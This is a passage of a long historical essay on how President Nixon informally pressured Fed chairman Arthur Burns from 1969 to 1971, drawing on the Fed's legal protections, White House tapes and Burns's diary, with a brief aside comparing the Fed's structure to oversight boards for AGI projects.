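# Arthur Burns, Richard Nixon and informal political pressure on a formally independent Federal Reserve

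## The Fed's legal protections and the choice of Burns as chairman, to January 1970

Arthur Burns was an American economist who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 31 January 1970 to 8 March 1978 (Federal Reserve History, *Arthur F. Burns*). President Richard Nixon, a longtime friend, chose him for the post. Before the November 1972 presidential election, Nixon pressed Burns, in person and through go-betweens, to let money and credit grow faster. They did grow faster, Nixon won by a landslide, and consumer prices rose 9.6 percent in 1973 and 11.8 percent in 1974. The economist Burton Abrams transcribed White House tapes of their conversations in *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (2006). He blamed Burns's policy for helping to start a costly boom and bust, but acknowledged that it may never be settled whether Burns gave in to Nixon or followed his own economic judgment.

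Nixon had no legal power to order any of this, because Congress had designed the Federal Reserve (the Fed) so that presidents could not command it, and that design was intact in 1970. The question of how a president can steer an official he cannot command also matters to anyone who would put an insulated board over another powerful institution, such as a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

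### The law as it stood in 1970

The Fed dates from 1913, and Congress gave it its modern form in the *Banking Act of 1935*. The Board of Governors in Washington heads the system, and the president appoints its seven members with the Senate's consent. The Board oversees twelve regional Reserve Banks, each with its own president and directors. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets monetary policy. Its voters are the seven governors and five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents, who take turns. Lindsey (2016), in *A Century of Monetary Policy at the Fed*, traces this seven-to-five majority to the 1935 Act. The Act also removed the Secretary of the Treasury from the Board, so no member of the president's cabinet had a vote on interest rates after that.

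A governor's full term lasts 14 years. Congress staggered the terms so that one expires every two years, and a governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Structure and Functions of the Federal Reserve System* (2010). A president in office for four years can therefore count on filling two of the seven seats, plus any that fall vacant early. Despite these limits, the Service considers appointments a way for the president and Congress to influence the Fed significantly.

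The law also protects governors against dismissal. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, as published by the Federal Reserve, says each governor holds office for 14 years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". Congress did not define "cause". Lawyers have generally taken such language to cover misconduct or neglect of duty, but not disagreement over policy.

The chairman's position was less secure than that of the other governors, because the chairman holds two posts: a seat on the Board for up to 14 years, and the chairmanship for four. In 1970 the president designated one of the governors as chairman without a separate Senate vote. John Roberts, later Chief Justice, looked into the history as a lawyer in the Reagan White House. He wrote in *Holdover Status of Federal Reserve Board Chairman* (Roberts 1983) that the office "did not require separate Senate confirmation" before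 Congress changed the law in 1977. Burns's hearing in December 1969 is consistent with this, since the Senate committee was considering only his nomination to the Board, although several senators spoke of him as the next chairman.

The law was less clear on whether the for-cause rule covered the chairmanship. The rule applies to "each member" and to the 14-year term, and the sentence on the chairmanship contains no similar rule. In January 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a neighboring clause, which lets "members" whose terms have expired stay on until a successor arrives, did not apply to the chairman as chairman. By the same reasoning, the removal rule would have protected Burns's seat but not his chairmanship. However, Congress had set a four-year term for the chairman, and a fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it at will. The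 1978 opinion dealt with vacancies, so the lawyers did not need to decide about dismissals. In 1970, then, a president could not dismiss a governor for his views on interest rates, but it was uncertain whether he could demote a chairman to ordinary governor.

The Fed's other safeguard was its own income. It earns interest on the government securities it holds and covers its costs from that interest, so it does not need Congress to vote it funds each year. William McChesney Martin, Burns's predecessor, thought this essential. Time magazine reported during Lyndon Johnson's presidency that Martin feared Congress would be tempted to tamper with policy if it controlled the Fed's funding. Senators could still complain about the Fed's spending, but one who asked about limousines and expense accounts at Burns's hearing conceded that this was "a matter of internal housekeeping".

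All of these protections rested on ordinary legislation, so Congress could change them without a constitutional amendment. Time described proposals from the same years to enlarge the Board from seven governors to twelve, make the Secretary of the Treasury its chairman and abolish the FOMC. At least four of the twelve governors would have been new presidential appointees.

### Interest rates, the money supply and the lag

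The Fed influences the economy through the price and quantity of credit. It lends to banks at the discount rate, which changes when a Reserve Bank proposes a new rate and the Board of Governors approves it. The Fed also steers the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, by trading government securities. When it buys securities, the payment adds to bank reserves, so banks have more to lend to each other and the rate falls. Selling has the opposite effect. In the 1960s the discount rate was the more prominent of the two, and changes in it made headlines. According to Abrams's figures, the discount rate was 6 percent and the federal funds rate 8.71 percent at the start of 1970, both very high for the time.

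The quantity side is the money supply. M1 counts cash and checking deposits, and M2 adds savings and small time deposits. Fed purchases of securities tend to make both grow. By the late 1960s a growing number of economists, led by Burns's former student Milton Friedman, held that money growth was the main thing to watch. Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a fairly steady 2 to 6 percent a year, and Congress's Joint Economic Committee had asked the Fed to explain any growth outside that range. Burns told the senators in 1969 that his first impression of the idea was favorable, though he wanted to hear the governors' objections.

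Monetary policy takes time to affect the economy. At the hearing, Senator Charles Goodell told Burns that the Fed's brakes, unlike a car's, grab three months, six months or a year after you push the button. Easier money lowers borrowing costs, which leads to more building, investment and hiring, and it usually affects jobs before prices. Easing that begins well before a November election can therefore reduce unemployment by the time people vote, while much of the inflation comes afterwards. Economists call the deliberate use of this gap a political business cycle.

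### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence consists of protections that a legislature can write into law, such as fixed terms, limits on removal and a separate budget. Actual independence is the degree to which officials decide without regard to what an outside power wants. For nine years the Fed had very little actual independence, despite having a great deal of formal independence.

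To help finance the war cheaply, the Fed agreed in April 1942, at the Treasury's request, to hold the interest rate on short-term Treasury bills at 3/8 of one percent. It also held the rate on long-term bonds at or below 2.5 percent. Romero explains in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* that the Fed had to buy whatever securities the market would not take at those rates. Every purchase added to the money supply, so the Fed gave up control of it completely. The commitment continued after the war. Consumer prices rose 17.6 percent between June 1946 and June 1947, but President Harry Truman and his Treasury Secretary insisted on low rates to protect the value of war bonds.

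The quarrel reached a crisis on 31 January 1951, during the Korean War, when Truman called the whole FOMC to the White House. Afterwards he announced, incorrectly, that its members had pledged to support the price of government securities for as long as the emergency lasted. Marriner Eccles, a governor whom Truman had declined to reappoint as chairman in 1948, gave the committee's account of the meeting to the press without asking his colleagues. Within weeks the Fed told the Treasury that it would no longer keep up the arrangement, and on 4 March 1951 the two issued a joint statement, the Treasury-Fed Accord, which freed monetary policy from the needs of government borrowing. The Fed accepted limits for a transitional period, however, and Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important* dates the full separation to 1953.

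Congress passed no new law in 1951, and the governors had the same 14-year terms and protection from dismissal before and after the Accord. But they had become more willing to refuse, and a public row made refusing easier. Eccles could join the row because he had kept his seat after losing the chairmanship, which is some evidence that long terms help even when they are not enough.

Martin negotiated the Accord for the Treasury and became chairman of the Fed soon afterwards. His best-known test came in 1965, when President Johnson was paying for both the Vietnam War and large domestic programs. Johnson's aide Joseph Califano recalled in *Interview XV* (1987), an oral history for the Johnson library, that the president "believed very deeply" in low interest rates. Fessenden (2016), in *1965*, reconstructs the dispute. Johnson kept asking Martin to wait for the January budget. Senator Richard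 Russell had told Martin in confidence that war spending was running about 25 percent above the official numbers, and Martin doubted that the budget would be honest.

On 29 November Gardner Ackley, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, sent President Johnson an urgent memorandum headed *Avoiding a Discount Rate Rise* (Ackley, 1965). Ackley warned that Martin meant to vote for an increase if any Reserve Bank proposed one. On 3 December the Board raised the discount rate from 4 to 4.5 percent, by four votes to three.

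In public, Johnson called the Board an independent agency and its decision an independent one, which he said he regretted (*Statement by the President on the Raising of the Discount Rate*, 1965). According to Marketplace's *A president and his Fed chair clash* (2020), he privately told his Treasury Secretary to find a "real articulate, able, tough guy" to take over the Fed, and learned that he could not dismiss a chairman merely for disagreeing with him. He then summoned Martin and his other economic advisers to his Texas ranch. Fessenden dates the confrontation to 5 December, but the transcript of *The President's News Conference at the LBJ Ranch* (Johnson, 1965) has the group meeting on Monday the 6th. Johnson accused Martin of running a rapier into him and called it despicable. Martin answered that the Federal Reserve Act made the Board responsible for interest rates, and that its decision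 had to be final in this case. The increase stood. The two men faced reporters together, and Time's *The Administration* reported that any hostility seemed to evaporate "like morning dew".

People usually describe the episode as a triumph of independence, and in one respect it was. The removal rule worked as Congress intended, because Johnson wanted to replace the chairman and could not. But the increase passed by only one vote, and Fessenden notes that two recent appointments, George Mitchell in 1961 and Sherman Maisel in 1965, had already tilted the Board toward easier money. One more appointment like these would have defeated the increase and prevented the dispute.

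Martin did not stay so firm. He had wanted to tighten policy earlier in 1965 but had held back, partly because he lacked the votes. In 1967 he eased in the hope that Johnson would push a tax increase through Congress, but the increase came only in 1968. By 1969 inflation had passed 5 percent, and Martin told Congress that the Fed had "been unwilling to take any real risks". Although Johnson could not make Martin give in on a given day, he got a good deal of accommodation from him over four years through promises, appeals to cooperation and delay.

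### The lesson Nixon drew from 1960

Nixon had his own grievance against Martin. In 1960, as Dwight Eisenhower's vice president, he narrowly lost the presidential election to John F. Kennedy. A recession had begun that spring, and Nixon believed that the Fed's tight money in the late 1950s had caused both the recession and his defeat.

Burns was born in 1904 in Stanislau, then part of Austria, and came to the United States at the age of ten. He became a professor at Columbia University and an authority on business cycles, and was Eisenhower's chief economic adviser from 1953 to 1956. In March 1960 he visited Nixon to warn him that the economy was likely to dip before November. Nixon recounted the visit in his memoir *Six Crises* (1962), which Abrams quotes, and wrote that Burns had unfortunately "turned out to be a good prophet." Burns urged him to seek an immediate "loosening up on credit"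 and more spending on national security where it could be justified. Nixon took the advice to the Cabinet, where most of those present opposed using federal credit and spending in this way unless a major recession was clearly coming.

Burns's advice was sound economics as far as it went, since the recession did come. But he was also advising a candidate about an election, and credit was the first item on his list. Nixon said privately that he would have beaten Kennedy if the administration had followed the advice. The episode shaped his view of what monetary policy could do for a president, and showed him that Burns had understood this before anyone else. Abrams suspects that Nixon valued Burns less as an eminent economist than as "a sympathetic Republican loyalist".

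In print, Burns opposed inflation. In *Prosperity Without Inflation* (1957), based on lectures at Fordham University, he saw no danger of runaway inflation unless monetary and fiscal policies became "utterly reckless". He noted with approval that the money supply had grown by only 4 percent in the two years to the end of 1956. But he warned that even gradual inflation distorts the calculation of profits and can accelerate without notice and end in depression. He wrote that inflation was "not an act of God" and that a mature people ought to be able to avoid it. He also said in the lectures that people will not support a fight against inflation if they fear they will lose their jobs as a result. When Senator William Proxmire read this back to him in 1969, Burns replied, "I strongly believe it."

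Burns's record on inflation was mixed. When Nixon announced his appointment in October 1969, Time's *Nixon's New Maestro of Money* called Burns "a stubborn anti-inflationist" and reported that almost his last words before the announcement were "We will not budge." It also noted that in the 1950s he had agreed to increases in spending and credit that Raymond Saulnier, his successor as Eisenhower's adviser, thought excessive.

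### From Counsellor to chairman

Martin's seat on the Board ran until 31 January 1970. Nixon, who took office in January 1969, could not shorten the term, but he tried to get Martin to leave early. Burns described an appointment with the president on 21 January in his diary, which the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library holds and has transcribed as *Transcript of Arthur F. Burns' Handwritten Journals* (2007). Burns asked whether Nixon had heard that Martin was reluctant to leave around 1 July. Nixon was unconcerned and said Martin would get out, as the two of them had already arranged. A month later, Martin had lunch with Burns and apologized for a remark about Burns's shortcomings as a candidate for the Fed. Burns told him it did not matter, then wrote that the "poor fellow" thought he owned the place. Martin stayed until the last day of his term.

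In the meantime Nixon needed a post for his next chairman, and on 21 January he told Burns that he would be Counsellor to the President, with Cabinet rank and responsibility for domestic policy. "I just gasped," Burns wrote. He had said before that he did not want a White House job, but Nixon smiled and waved the objection aside. Burns worked on the president's staff for a year, and in the first weeks he saw Nixon nearly every day. Fessenden reports that many scholars think the compromising of Burns's chairmanship began with this arrangement.

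A dispute over welfare that year shows how the two men handled disagreement. Nixon wanted to extend federal income support to the working poor. Burns thought the plan a "mad adventure" and had written repeated memoranda against it. In August 1969 Nixon settled on the plan and sent John Ehrlichman, a senior aide, to tell Burns not to worry because it would not get through Congress. Burns was astounded. He wondered why the president had sent an emissary and whether Nixon had any real convictions. He considered resigning but decided against it because his departure would have been "a political bombshell" and he was unwilling to hurt an old friend. He defended the plan on television, confining himself to the parts he could honestly support, and consoled himself that he had told the truth, "though not the entire truth". Nixon telephoned within minutes to tell him how much his loyalty meant, and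 telephoned again half an hour later to repeat it.

Burns did nothing improper in giving that kind of support, which a White House aide owes the president but a Fed chairman does not. He was about to move from one job to the other, and he would still be dealing with his friend Nixon through the same go-between.

On 23 October 1969, just after the announcement, Nixon met Burns again, with Ehrlichman present. The only account of the meeting is in Ehrlichman's memoir, *Witness to Power* (1982), which Abrams quotes. Nixon complained that Martin had always acted six months too late and told Burns, "I'm counting on you, Arthur, to keep us out of a recession." Burns replied that he did not like to be late. Nixon said that the Fed and the money supply mattered more than anything the Bureau of the Budget did, and that Burns should come to see him privately at any time. He then mentioned "the myth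 of the autonomous Fed" and gave a short laugh. He said that a senator might ask about their friendship at the confirmation hearing and that appearances would be important, so Burns could call Ehrlichman to get messages to him, and Ehrlichman would call Burns.

If the account is accurate, Nixon set up a back channel three months before Burns took office, for private contact that would leave no public record at the time. The account is one participant's recollection, published thirteen years later, and the quoted dialogue is almost certainly not exact. The White House recording system had not yet been installed, and Burns made no diary entries between 21 August 1969 and 7 November 1970. The substance is believable because Burns recorded that Nixon had used Ehrlichman in just this way in August, and because Nixon soon said something milder in public about private advice to the Fed.

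The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency heard Burns on 18 December. The hearing (Senate Committee on Banking and Currency, *Nomination of Arthur F. Burns*, 1970) lasted less than two hours, and much of it concerned mortgages. Senator Thomas McIntyre came closest to the question Nixon had foreseen when he asked whether a man who had helped make the administration's economic policy could act independently of it. Burns replied that he had had almost nothing to do with monetary policy and would be "fully independent". He told Proxmire that the Board "must exercise its own judgment always", and that if it came into open conflict with the Treasury he would do what was sound for the country, regardless of partisan advantage. Nobody asked how often he expected to talk to the president, or through whom.

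Several senators also pressed Burns for easier credit, especially for housing. Burns testified that in normal conditions he would already favor some easing, and that he was holding back only because businesses did not yet believe the government would fight inflation. He said monetary policy could be loosened if Congress and the president produced a sound budget, and that he would consider himself a failure if interest rates stayed near their current level for the next few years. He also rejected wage and price controls for the time being, though he began to revise that position within months. Burns thus leaned toward easing before he became chairman, for reasons he gave in public, which makes it harder to attribute his later policy to Nixon's pressure.

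Martin left in low spirits, and at his White House farewell party he apologized for the state in which he was handing over the Fed, amid what he called "the wildest inflation since the Civil War". On 30 January 1970 Nixon told reporters that the new chairman was "one of the most independent men I know", a remark that Time later quoted alongside what he said the next day. Burns took the oath in the East Room on 31 January, and the guests rose to applaud. Nixon's *Remarks at the Swearing In of Dr. Arthur F. Burns* record that he told Burns this was "a standing vote of appreciation in advance for lower interest rates and more money". He said he respected the Fed's independence and would convey his strong views to Burns privately in meetings of the Quadriad, the president's informal group of four senior economic officials, which included the Fed chairman. He said he hoped that "independently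 he will conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed".

The remark was a joke, made openly. Presidents had met Fed chairmen in the Quadriad before, and a president may properly have views on interest rates. The Ehrlichman channel was different because Nixon meant to keep it secret.

### Choosing for loyalty

A limit on removal helps an official who has already defied the president, as Martin had defied Johnson by 1965. A president can avoid that conflict by appointing a friend. Suppose two candidates hold the same views on inflation, but only one would loosen money if the president asked. If the president appoints that candidate, he has no need to threaten or dismiss him, so no court or senator has occasion to apply the words "for cause". The 14-year term still shields the appointee from pressure by others, but not from the influence of the president to whom he is loyal.

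Presidents may properly choose governors for their opinions. Congress gave them the appointments for that reason, and voters would otherwise have little say over monetary policy. But it is hard to tell whether an appointee is acting from opinion or loyalty until the president who chose him changes his mind. In October 1969 Nixon and Burns both wanted tight money. Time asked what would happen once Nixon decided to switch from fighting inflation to fighting recession and quietly called on the chairman to ease. The magazine was unsure that Burns would listen. It thought the more likely danger might be a Fed chairman who put pressure on the president, because people in Washington said that "when Arthur talks, Nixon listens".

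The Senate could not easily tell one motive from the other. Burns was plainly qualified. Friedman called the appointment "splendid", and Proxmire, a Democrat, thought it one of the best that Nixon had made. Senators can use a hearing to test a nominee's knowledge of economics and to obtain a promise of independence, but a nominee loyal to the president will make the same promise as an independent one. Burns may well have meant his promise. He was proud and famously slow to change his mind, and he had argued with Nixon for months over welfare before he gave in.

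Burns could serve on the Board for up to 14 years without being reappointed, but his first term as chairman would end early in 1974. Whoever won the presidential election of November 1972 would decide whether he got a second.

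## The quarrel over wages, money and loyalty, February 1970 to early August 1971

During Burns's first eighteen months as chairman, he and Nixon quarreled in public over wages and prices and in private over the money supply. Burns wanted the government to restrain wage and price increases, and he kept saying so after Nixon had decided against it. Nixon wanted a strong economy in time for the 1972 election and enough growth in the money supply to support it. He also wanted Burns, an old friend, to stop contradicting him in front of reporters.

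### The tapes and the diary

Most of what we know about the private side of the quarrel comes from two records. In February 1971 Secret Service technicians hid microphones in the Oval Office at Nixon's request. Burns, like nearly every other visitor, did not know about them. The tapes preserve some of the words people used. Abrams had no official transcripts, so he made his own, but on many recordings background noise and people talking at once had garbled the words. For other meetings there are only archivists' logs, which list the subjects discussed but not what anyone said. The archivists also withheld passages on national security.

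Burns's diary records his reasons and feelings, but he often wrote entries days after the event and sometimes stopped for months. He wrote it by hand, and the archivists who transcribed it put doubtful words in brackets. Burns also judged his own conduct in it, and usually approved. But after describing a tirade by Nixon in March 1971, he admitted that he was "not really sure that he said all of this".

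Neither record covers the first nine months of Burns's chairmanship, but the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, describes the day Burns took the oath, 31 January 1970. Haldeman (1970), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, noted that Nixon spent an hour alone with Burns before the ceremony, then called Haldeman in and told him, in front of Burns, to arrange regular meetings of the Quadriad, at least once a month and whenever Burns thought it advisable. Haldeman was to tell the Treasury Secretary, David Kennedy, that the president felt it was time for a meeting, so that Kennedy would still feel in charge. Haldeman thought Nixon was "really playing to Arthur's ego".

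### Cheaper credit and the Pepperdine speech

Credit became much cheaper in Burns's first year, as these figures from Abrams show.

| Date | Federal funds rate | 10-year Treasury rate | Discount rate | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | 8.71% | 7.88% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 1 July 1970 | 7.23% | 7.64% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 January 1971 | 4.82% | 6.50% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 1 July 1971 | 5.07% | 6.69% | 4.75% | 6.0% |

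Burns (1971) explained the change to a congressional committee on 19 February 1971. He testified that monetary restraint had been most intense at the beginning of 1970. The Fed had first tried to provide enough stimulus to stop the economy's weaknesses from building up while inflation eased. Later in the year, it had paid more attention to shortages of ready money and to financing a recovery.

The recession of December 1969 to November 1970 is enough to explain much of this easing. Unemployment rose by two percentage points, and Burns had told the Senate before he took office that he leaned toward easier credit. The fall in rates during 1970 is weak evidence of pressure, since Nixon wanted lower rates but a central bank would ordinarily cut them in a recession anyway.

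Consumer price inflation fell less than economists expected, from 6.2 percent in 1969 to 5.3 percent in 1970. Burns concluded that wage settlements were now pushing prices up even when demand was weak, and that tight money could not stop this without unacceptable economic harm. From May 1970 he argued in public for an incomes policy, meaning government guidance or control of wages and prices. *Statements and Speeches of Arthur F. Burns* includes his address on stabilization policies to the American Bankers Association at Hot Springs, Virginia, that month. Nixon and his Council of Economic Advisers at first opposed an incomes policy, and Abrams takes Burns's persistence as a sign that Burns kept considerable political independence.

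On 20 November 1970 Burns spent an hour and three quarters with Nixon. Newspapers had predicted a confrontation over the money supply, but by Burns's account the president asked only two or three questions about money and credit. Burns urged the White House to pursue faster tax write-offs for business investment, a value-added tax, and ten measures that he grouped under incomes policy, many of them meant to make the labor market work better. He thought faster money growth could not be the answer because people were hesitating to use the money they had. He also used the election to argue for his program, telling Nixon that "the chances for his success in 1972" would be best if he moved promptly.

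That day Burns also turned down the post of Secretary of the Treasury, which Nixon had suggested to him before the midterm elections of 3 November. He was flattered and briefly tempted, but he wrote that he liked his independence and choked at the thought of the "politically twisted speeches" he might have to make. If Burns had accepted, Nixon could have chosen another chairman for the Fed, although nothing in the diary suggests that he made the offer for that reason.

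Burns planned to set out his views on wages and prices on 7 December in Los Angeles, in a lecture series run by Pepperdine College. On 4 December William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, telephoned to offer advice on the speech and pass on the president's concern. Nixon called the next afternoon, an hour before Burns left for the airport. He complained that Martin had liked to attract attention, and said he was sure Burns would not want to air their differences in public. He also said he would move further toward an incomes policy in due course. Burns offered to read him the two or three pages on the subject, and did so "rapidly (and somewhat nervously)". Nixon said he was pleased.

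Burns (1970) opened the speech, *The Basis for Lasting Prosperity*, by recalling a warning he had given in the same city nearly three years before, that once inflation engulfs an economy, its policymakers no longer have any good choices. He then made his proposals for wages and prices. Burns does not mention changing a word after Nixon's call. But he had read the president a draft and waited for his verdict, and he had already "practiced great restraint" in writing it, to avoid talk of a confrontation. The call concerned wages, over which the Fed had no authority, and did not touch monetary policy, but it accustomed both men to clearing Burns's public words in private.

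### The meeting of 5 March 1971

By the following March the Quadriad consisted of Burns; John Connally, a former Democratic governor of Texas who had become Treasury Secretary in February; George Shultz, director of the Office of Management and Budget; and Paul McCracken, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. Unemployment was close to 6 percent. Burns had been telling Congress that the economy was short of confidence rather than money. According to Econlib's *Nixonflation*, which quotes the tapes, he told Nixon the same in February and warned that flooding the banks further could bring "awful problems in 1972 and beyond".

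Nixon met the group on 5 March, and Burns found his performance "startling and even frightening". The president "looked wild", raged against the press and rebuked his advisers for not presenting all economic news cheerfully. Connally nodded charmingly, Shultz kept silent and McCracken was too frightened to speak. When Burns replied that McCracken could not get away with prevarication, Nixon attacked Burns for wanting to be independent, make a name for himself and preach about incomes policy. Nixon was also friendly at times. He recalled an earlier talk in which his hopes for a supersonic airliner had moved Burns, and he invited Burns to his wife's birthday party. Burns wrote afterwards that he was convinced "the President will do anything to be reelected".

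The archivists' log of the tape, in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 462-13* (1971), supports Burns on the subjects he recorded, though not on how Nixon looked. It has many entries on unity, confidence and public statements. It also has a long passage on the need for lower interest rates, the growth of M1, possible action by the Fed and the effect on foreign capital. Burns left that passage out of his diary, which gives the impression that the meeting was only about loyalty and optimism. After Burns and McCracken left, Nixon, Connally and Shultz talked about Burns, the effect of his actions on the administration, and Nixon's own demeanor.

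Burns expected the harassment of the Fed to continue and resolved to resist it. He thought that by standing firm he would serve the economy, "and thereby also the President". Even when Nixon alarmed him most, Burns counted Nixon's political success among the reasons for defying him.

### Two records of 19 March 1971

After a church service that month, Burns whispered to Nixon that he needed to see him privately. He wanted to discuss what he called a war of nerves by the White House staff. A journalist had told him that Haldeman and Shultz "had their bayonets out" for him. On 18 March Connally came to him with the same warning and advised him to see the president. Burns and Nixon met the next day, shortly before Nixon flew to New York for a funeral.

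Hughes, Matthews and Selverstone transcribed a long excerpt from the tape in *Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971*. It begins partway through an appeal by Burns, who said that he had come to America as an immigrant boy, could have earned far more in business, and had taken the job to repay a debt to the country and to help Nixon. Nixon replied that he did not doubt Burns's loyalty. He acknowledged that a Fed chairman could not undermine his own independence, and said that he did not want a "presidential puppet".

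Nixon told Burns that this was the last chance for a conservative administration to survive, and that they had to do their best to make the economy "look good next year". He said he could never have talked this way with Martin, whom he called a worse economist and a worse politician. They needed a united front, he said, because everyone knew they were friends and the press would treat any difference between them as a breach. He called this "more a political than an economic problem". He asked Burns to take the initiative in developing a very close relationship with Connally and to see him often. Shultz and McCracken were able economists, Nixon said, but only he, Burns and Connally knew anything about politics. He suggested that the three of them might meet from time to time, apart from the Quadriad, to discuss the political effects of economic policy. He assured Burns that he would forget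 whatever they said to each other.

Nixon also said that Burns had promised him 5 percent growth in the money supply and that he had depended on Burns to achieve it. Burns agreed that this was the goal and said, "It's at six percent now. I got it up to six." Nixon admitted that he would not know the difference between 3 percent and 15, but said he counted on Burns to keep money growing at a good strong rate.

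Near the end, they discussed unemployment. Nixon did not want it to fall too fast, because he considered the following year more important. "But I think we've really got to think of goosing it," he said, and Burns answered, "Yes." Nixon suggested late summer and fall, to affect 1972, and then remarked that there was "a hell of a lag". Burns answered "Exactly" both times. Nixon then recalled Burns's warning before the 1960 election, and Burns began to correct him on the details, but the noise of the president's helicopter drowned out the rest.

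Burns wrote his account two days later. He listed seven things that he had told the president:

1. Nixon's friendship was one of the three that had counted most in his life, and he wanted to keep it if he possibly could.
2. He had taken the post to repay an immigrant's debt to the nation.
3. There had never been the slightest conflict between doing what was right for the economy and serving Nixon's political interests.
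4. If such a conflict arose, he would tell Nixon at once and they would look for a solution together.
5. The sniping by White House staff had no influence on Fed policy, and only evidence that the policy was harming the nation would move him.
6. The staff had created an atmosphere of confrontation, which exaggerated the real differences.
7. Squabbling among high officials, or the appearance of it, could weaken confidence and hurt the recovery.

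He wrote that Nixon, in reply, promised to stop the sniping, agreed with Burns's policy, and said he preferred a slow start to the recovery, which might gather momentum in 1972.

The accounts agree on the immigrant's debt, the slow start, the reliance on Connally and the low opinion of Shultz and McCracken as politicians. Burns left out "goosing", the plan to time it for the election, his own assent, and the figures of 5 and 6 percent. He presents the timing only as Nixon's preference about the pace of recovery. Most of Burns's seven points, including the one about sniping, are missing from the transcript. This does not count against him, because the published text is an excerpt that opens partway through the conversation, and he may well have made those points earlier.

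Burns's "Exactly" plainly endorsed the timing, a stimulus in 1971 for the sake of 1972, but not necessarily any particular measure. Nixon did not say what "goosing" would consist of. Earlier in the conversation he had talked of waiting for the April figures and then perhaps going on "another tax kick", so he may have meant taxes as well as money. Burns also said "Oh, perfect" and "you're perfect" to the president in the same half-hour, so his "Exactly" may have been partly flattery. The exchange about the money supply is more specific and in some ways more troubling, because the chairman of the Fed was reporting progress toward a target he had privately promised the president. The target itself was not extravagant, since it lay within the Joint Economic Committee's range.

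In the transcript, Burns answers the "goosing" remark with "Yes" and "Exactly." Econlib's essay gives a braver reply, that lower interest rates could hasten an international monetary crisis. Burns may have said this earlier that day or at another meeting in March, but it was not his reply to the "goosing" remark.

Burns's third and fourth points matter as much as the tape. In 1969 he had promised the Senate to put sound policy above partisan advantage. Now he was promising Nixon that if the two ever conflicted, he and Nixon would work it out together. He also believed that sound policy and partisan advantage never had conflicted. A chairman who believes this will find it hard to notice when he is giving way, because each concession will look to him like good policy.

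Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012), in *The Political Business Cycle*, drew on the tapes to argue that Nixon manipulated Burns and the Fed into a political business cycle, and that he understood the economic risks. The conversation of 19 March is good evidence of what Nixon intended, but proving that he succeeded would also require evidence that the Fed changed its policy to suit him. For the next few months, Burns was arguing for something else.

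### Higher rates in spring, a lecture in June

The sniping stopped, and Burns noted on 12 April that Shultz was going out of his way to say nice things about him. In an entry dated 4 May, Burns described telling Nixon why he thought "some prompt increase of short-term interest rates was essential", for both domestic and international reasons. Dollars were pouring into Germany, and higher American rates would give their owners a reason to keep them in the United States. Burns gave this advice six or seven weeks after "Exactly", and a president hoping for easy money would not have welcomed it.

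The Fed's rates moved somewhat in that direction. On 1 July 1971 the federal funds rate was a quarter of a point higher than at the start of the year, though the discount rate had fallen to 4.75 percent over the same six months. Abrams reports that the Board cut the discount rate by a quarter of a point in November, to 4.75 percent, so the Board must have raised it to 5 percent after 1 July and after the angriest meeting that Burns and Nixon ever had.

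That meeting took place on 28 June and had little to do with interest rates. Burns had written to Nixon urging a new policy, including a board to review wage and price increases. On Saturday the 26th, Nixon went over the economy and the budget at Camp David. Haldeman's list of those who attended included Connally, Shultz and McCracken, but not Burns. On Monday Nixon called in his economic officials, announced his decisions and walked out. As Haldeman recorded it, Nixon told them that his decisions were final, that there would be no wage and price board, and that Connally would be the only spokesman. Anyone who disagreed could send the president a memorandum, but an official who argued in the press would be fired.

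Nixon could not fire a governor of the Fed for arguing in the press. Burns came to the Oval Office just after five that afternoon and found Connally waiting for the same appointment. In his diary, Burns wrote that Nixon was ill at ease but had rehearsed his part. Nixon told him that he had decided against the review board and that everyone in the economic field must now speak with one voice. Burns's status was special, Nixon said, but he too would have to conform to announced policy. Nixon said he was tired of people who sought a footnote in the history books, and Burns saw "uncontrolled cruelty" in his twisted features as he spoke. Nixon also admitted that officials spoiled the drama of his announcement when they urged a policy before he had adopted it.

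Connally then complained about a New York Times article that praised the Pepperdine speech, which was by then more than six months old. Burns took the chance to answer. He said he would repeat his earlier views when he testified before Congress on Wednesday, because he owed Congress an honest opinion and could not suddenly feign ignorance. When Nixon warned that people would see this as a breach between them, Burns said that would be most unfortunate, and that he had always been Nixon's true friend and expected to remain so. He went home convinced that Nixon would accept him only if he "yielded completely".

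In this case the tape log closely matches the diary. The archivists' entries in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 531-16* (1971) deal overwhelmingly with wage and price controls, taxes, Burns's coming testimony and the need for a single spokesman. Monetary policy appears twice, without detail, in the log of the 51-minute meeting. Writers who cite this confrontation as an example of pressure on the money supply go further than the evidence supports.

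Nixon had a reasonable complaint, too. The law protected the Fed's decisions about money and credit, but wages, prices and taxes were the business of the president and Congress. A president might fairly object when the head of the central bank campaigned for a policy the president had rejected. Burns's answer was also reasonable, since Congress had called him to testify and he believed that monetary policy alone could not stop this inflation. He kept speaking out, and that summer he told Congress, in words that Abrams quotes, that "the rules of economics are not working in quite the way they used to".

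### The leaks of July 1971

In late July newspapers reported that Nixon's advisers were urging him to enlarge the Board of Governors and bring the Fed under White House control. They also reported that Burns had asked for a large pay raise and that Nixon had refused. Haldeman wrote on 28 July that the White House had leaked these stories and that Burns was "pretty upset, as it was intended that it would".

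The salary story was false. A review of government organization had recommended a higher salary for the chairman, to match the standing of central bankers abroad, and Burns had declined it. By his own account, he insisted that any increase should go to his successor. Safire later wrote, according to Abrams, that Burns had suggested a pay cut. The lie made the country's best-known advocate of wage restraint look like a hypocrite.

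The other story was a threat to enlarge the Board, which Burns understood to mean an increase from 7 members to 14. Eight votes would then make a majority, so the seven new governors would need only one ally. On the FOMC, governors would outnumber Reserve Bank presidents by fourteen to five instead of seven to five. Nixon would need Congress to change the law, and the Democrats controlled both houses. But the Fed also had critics among the Democrats, and similar proposals had circulated under Johnson.

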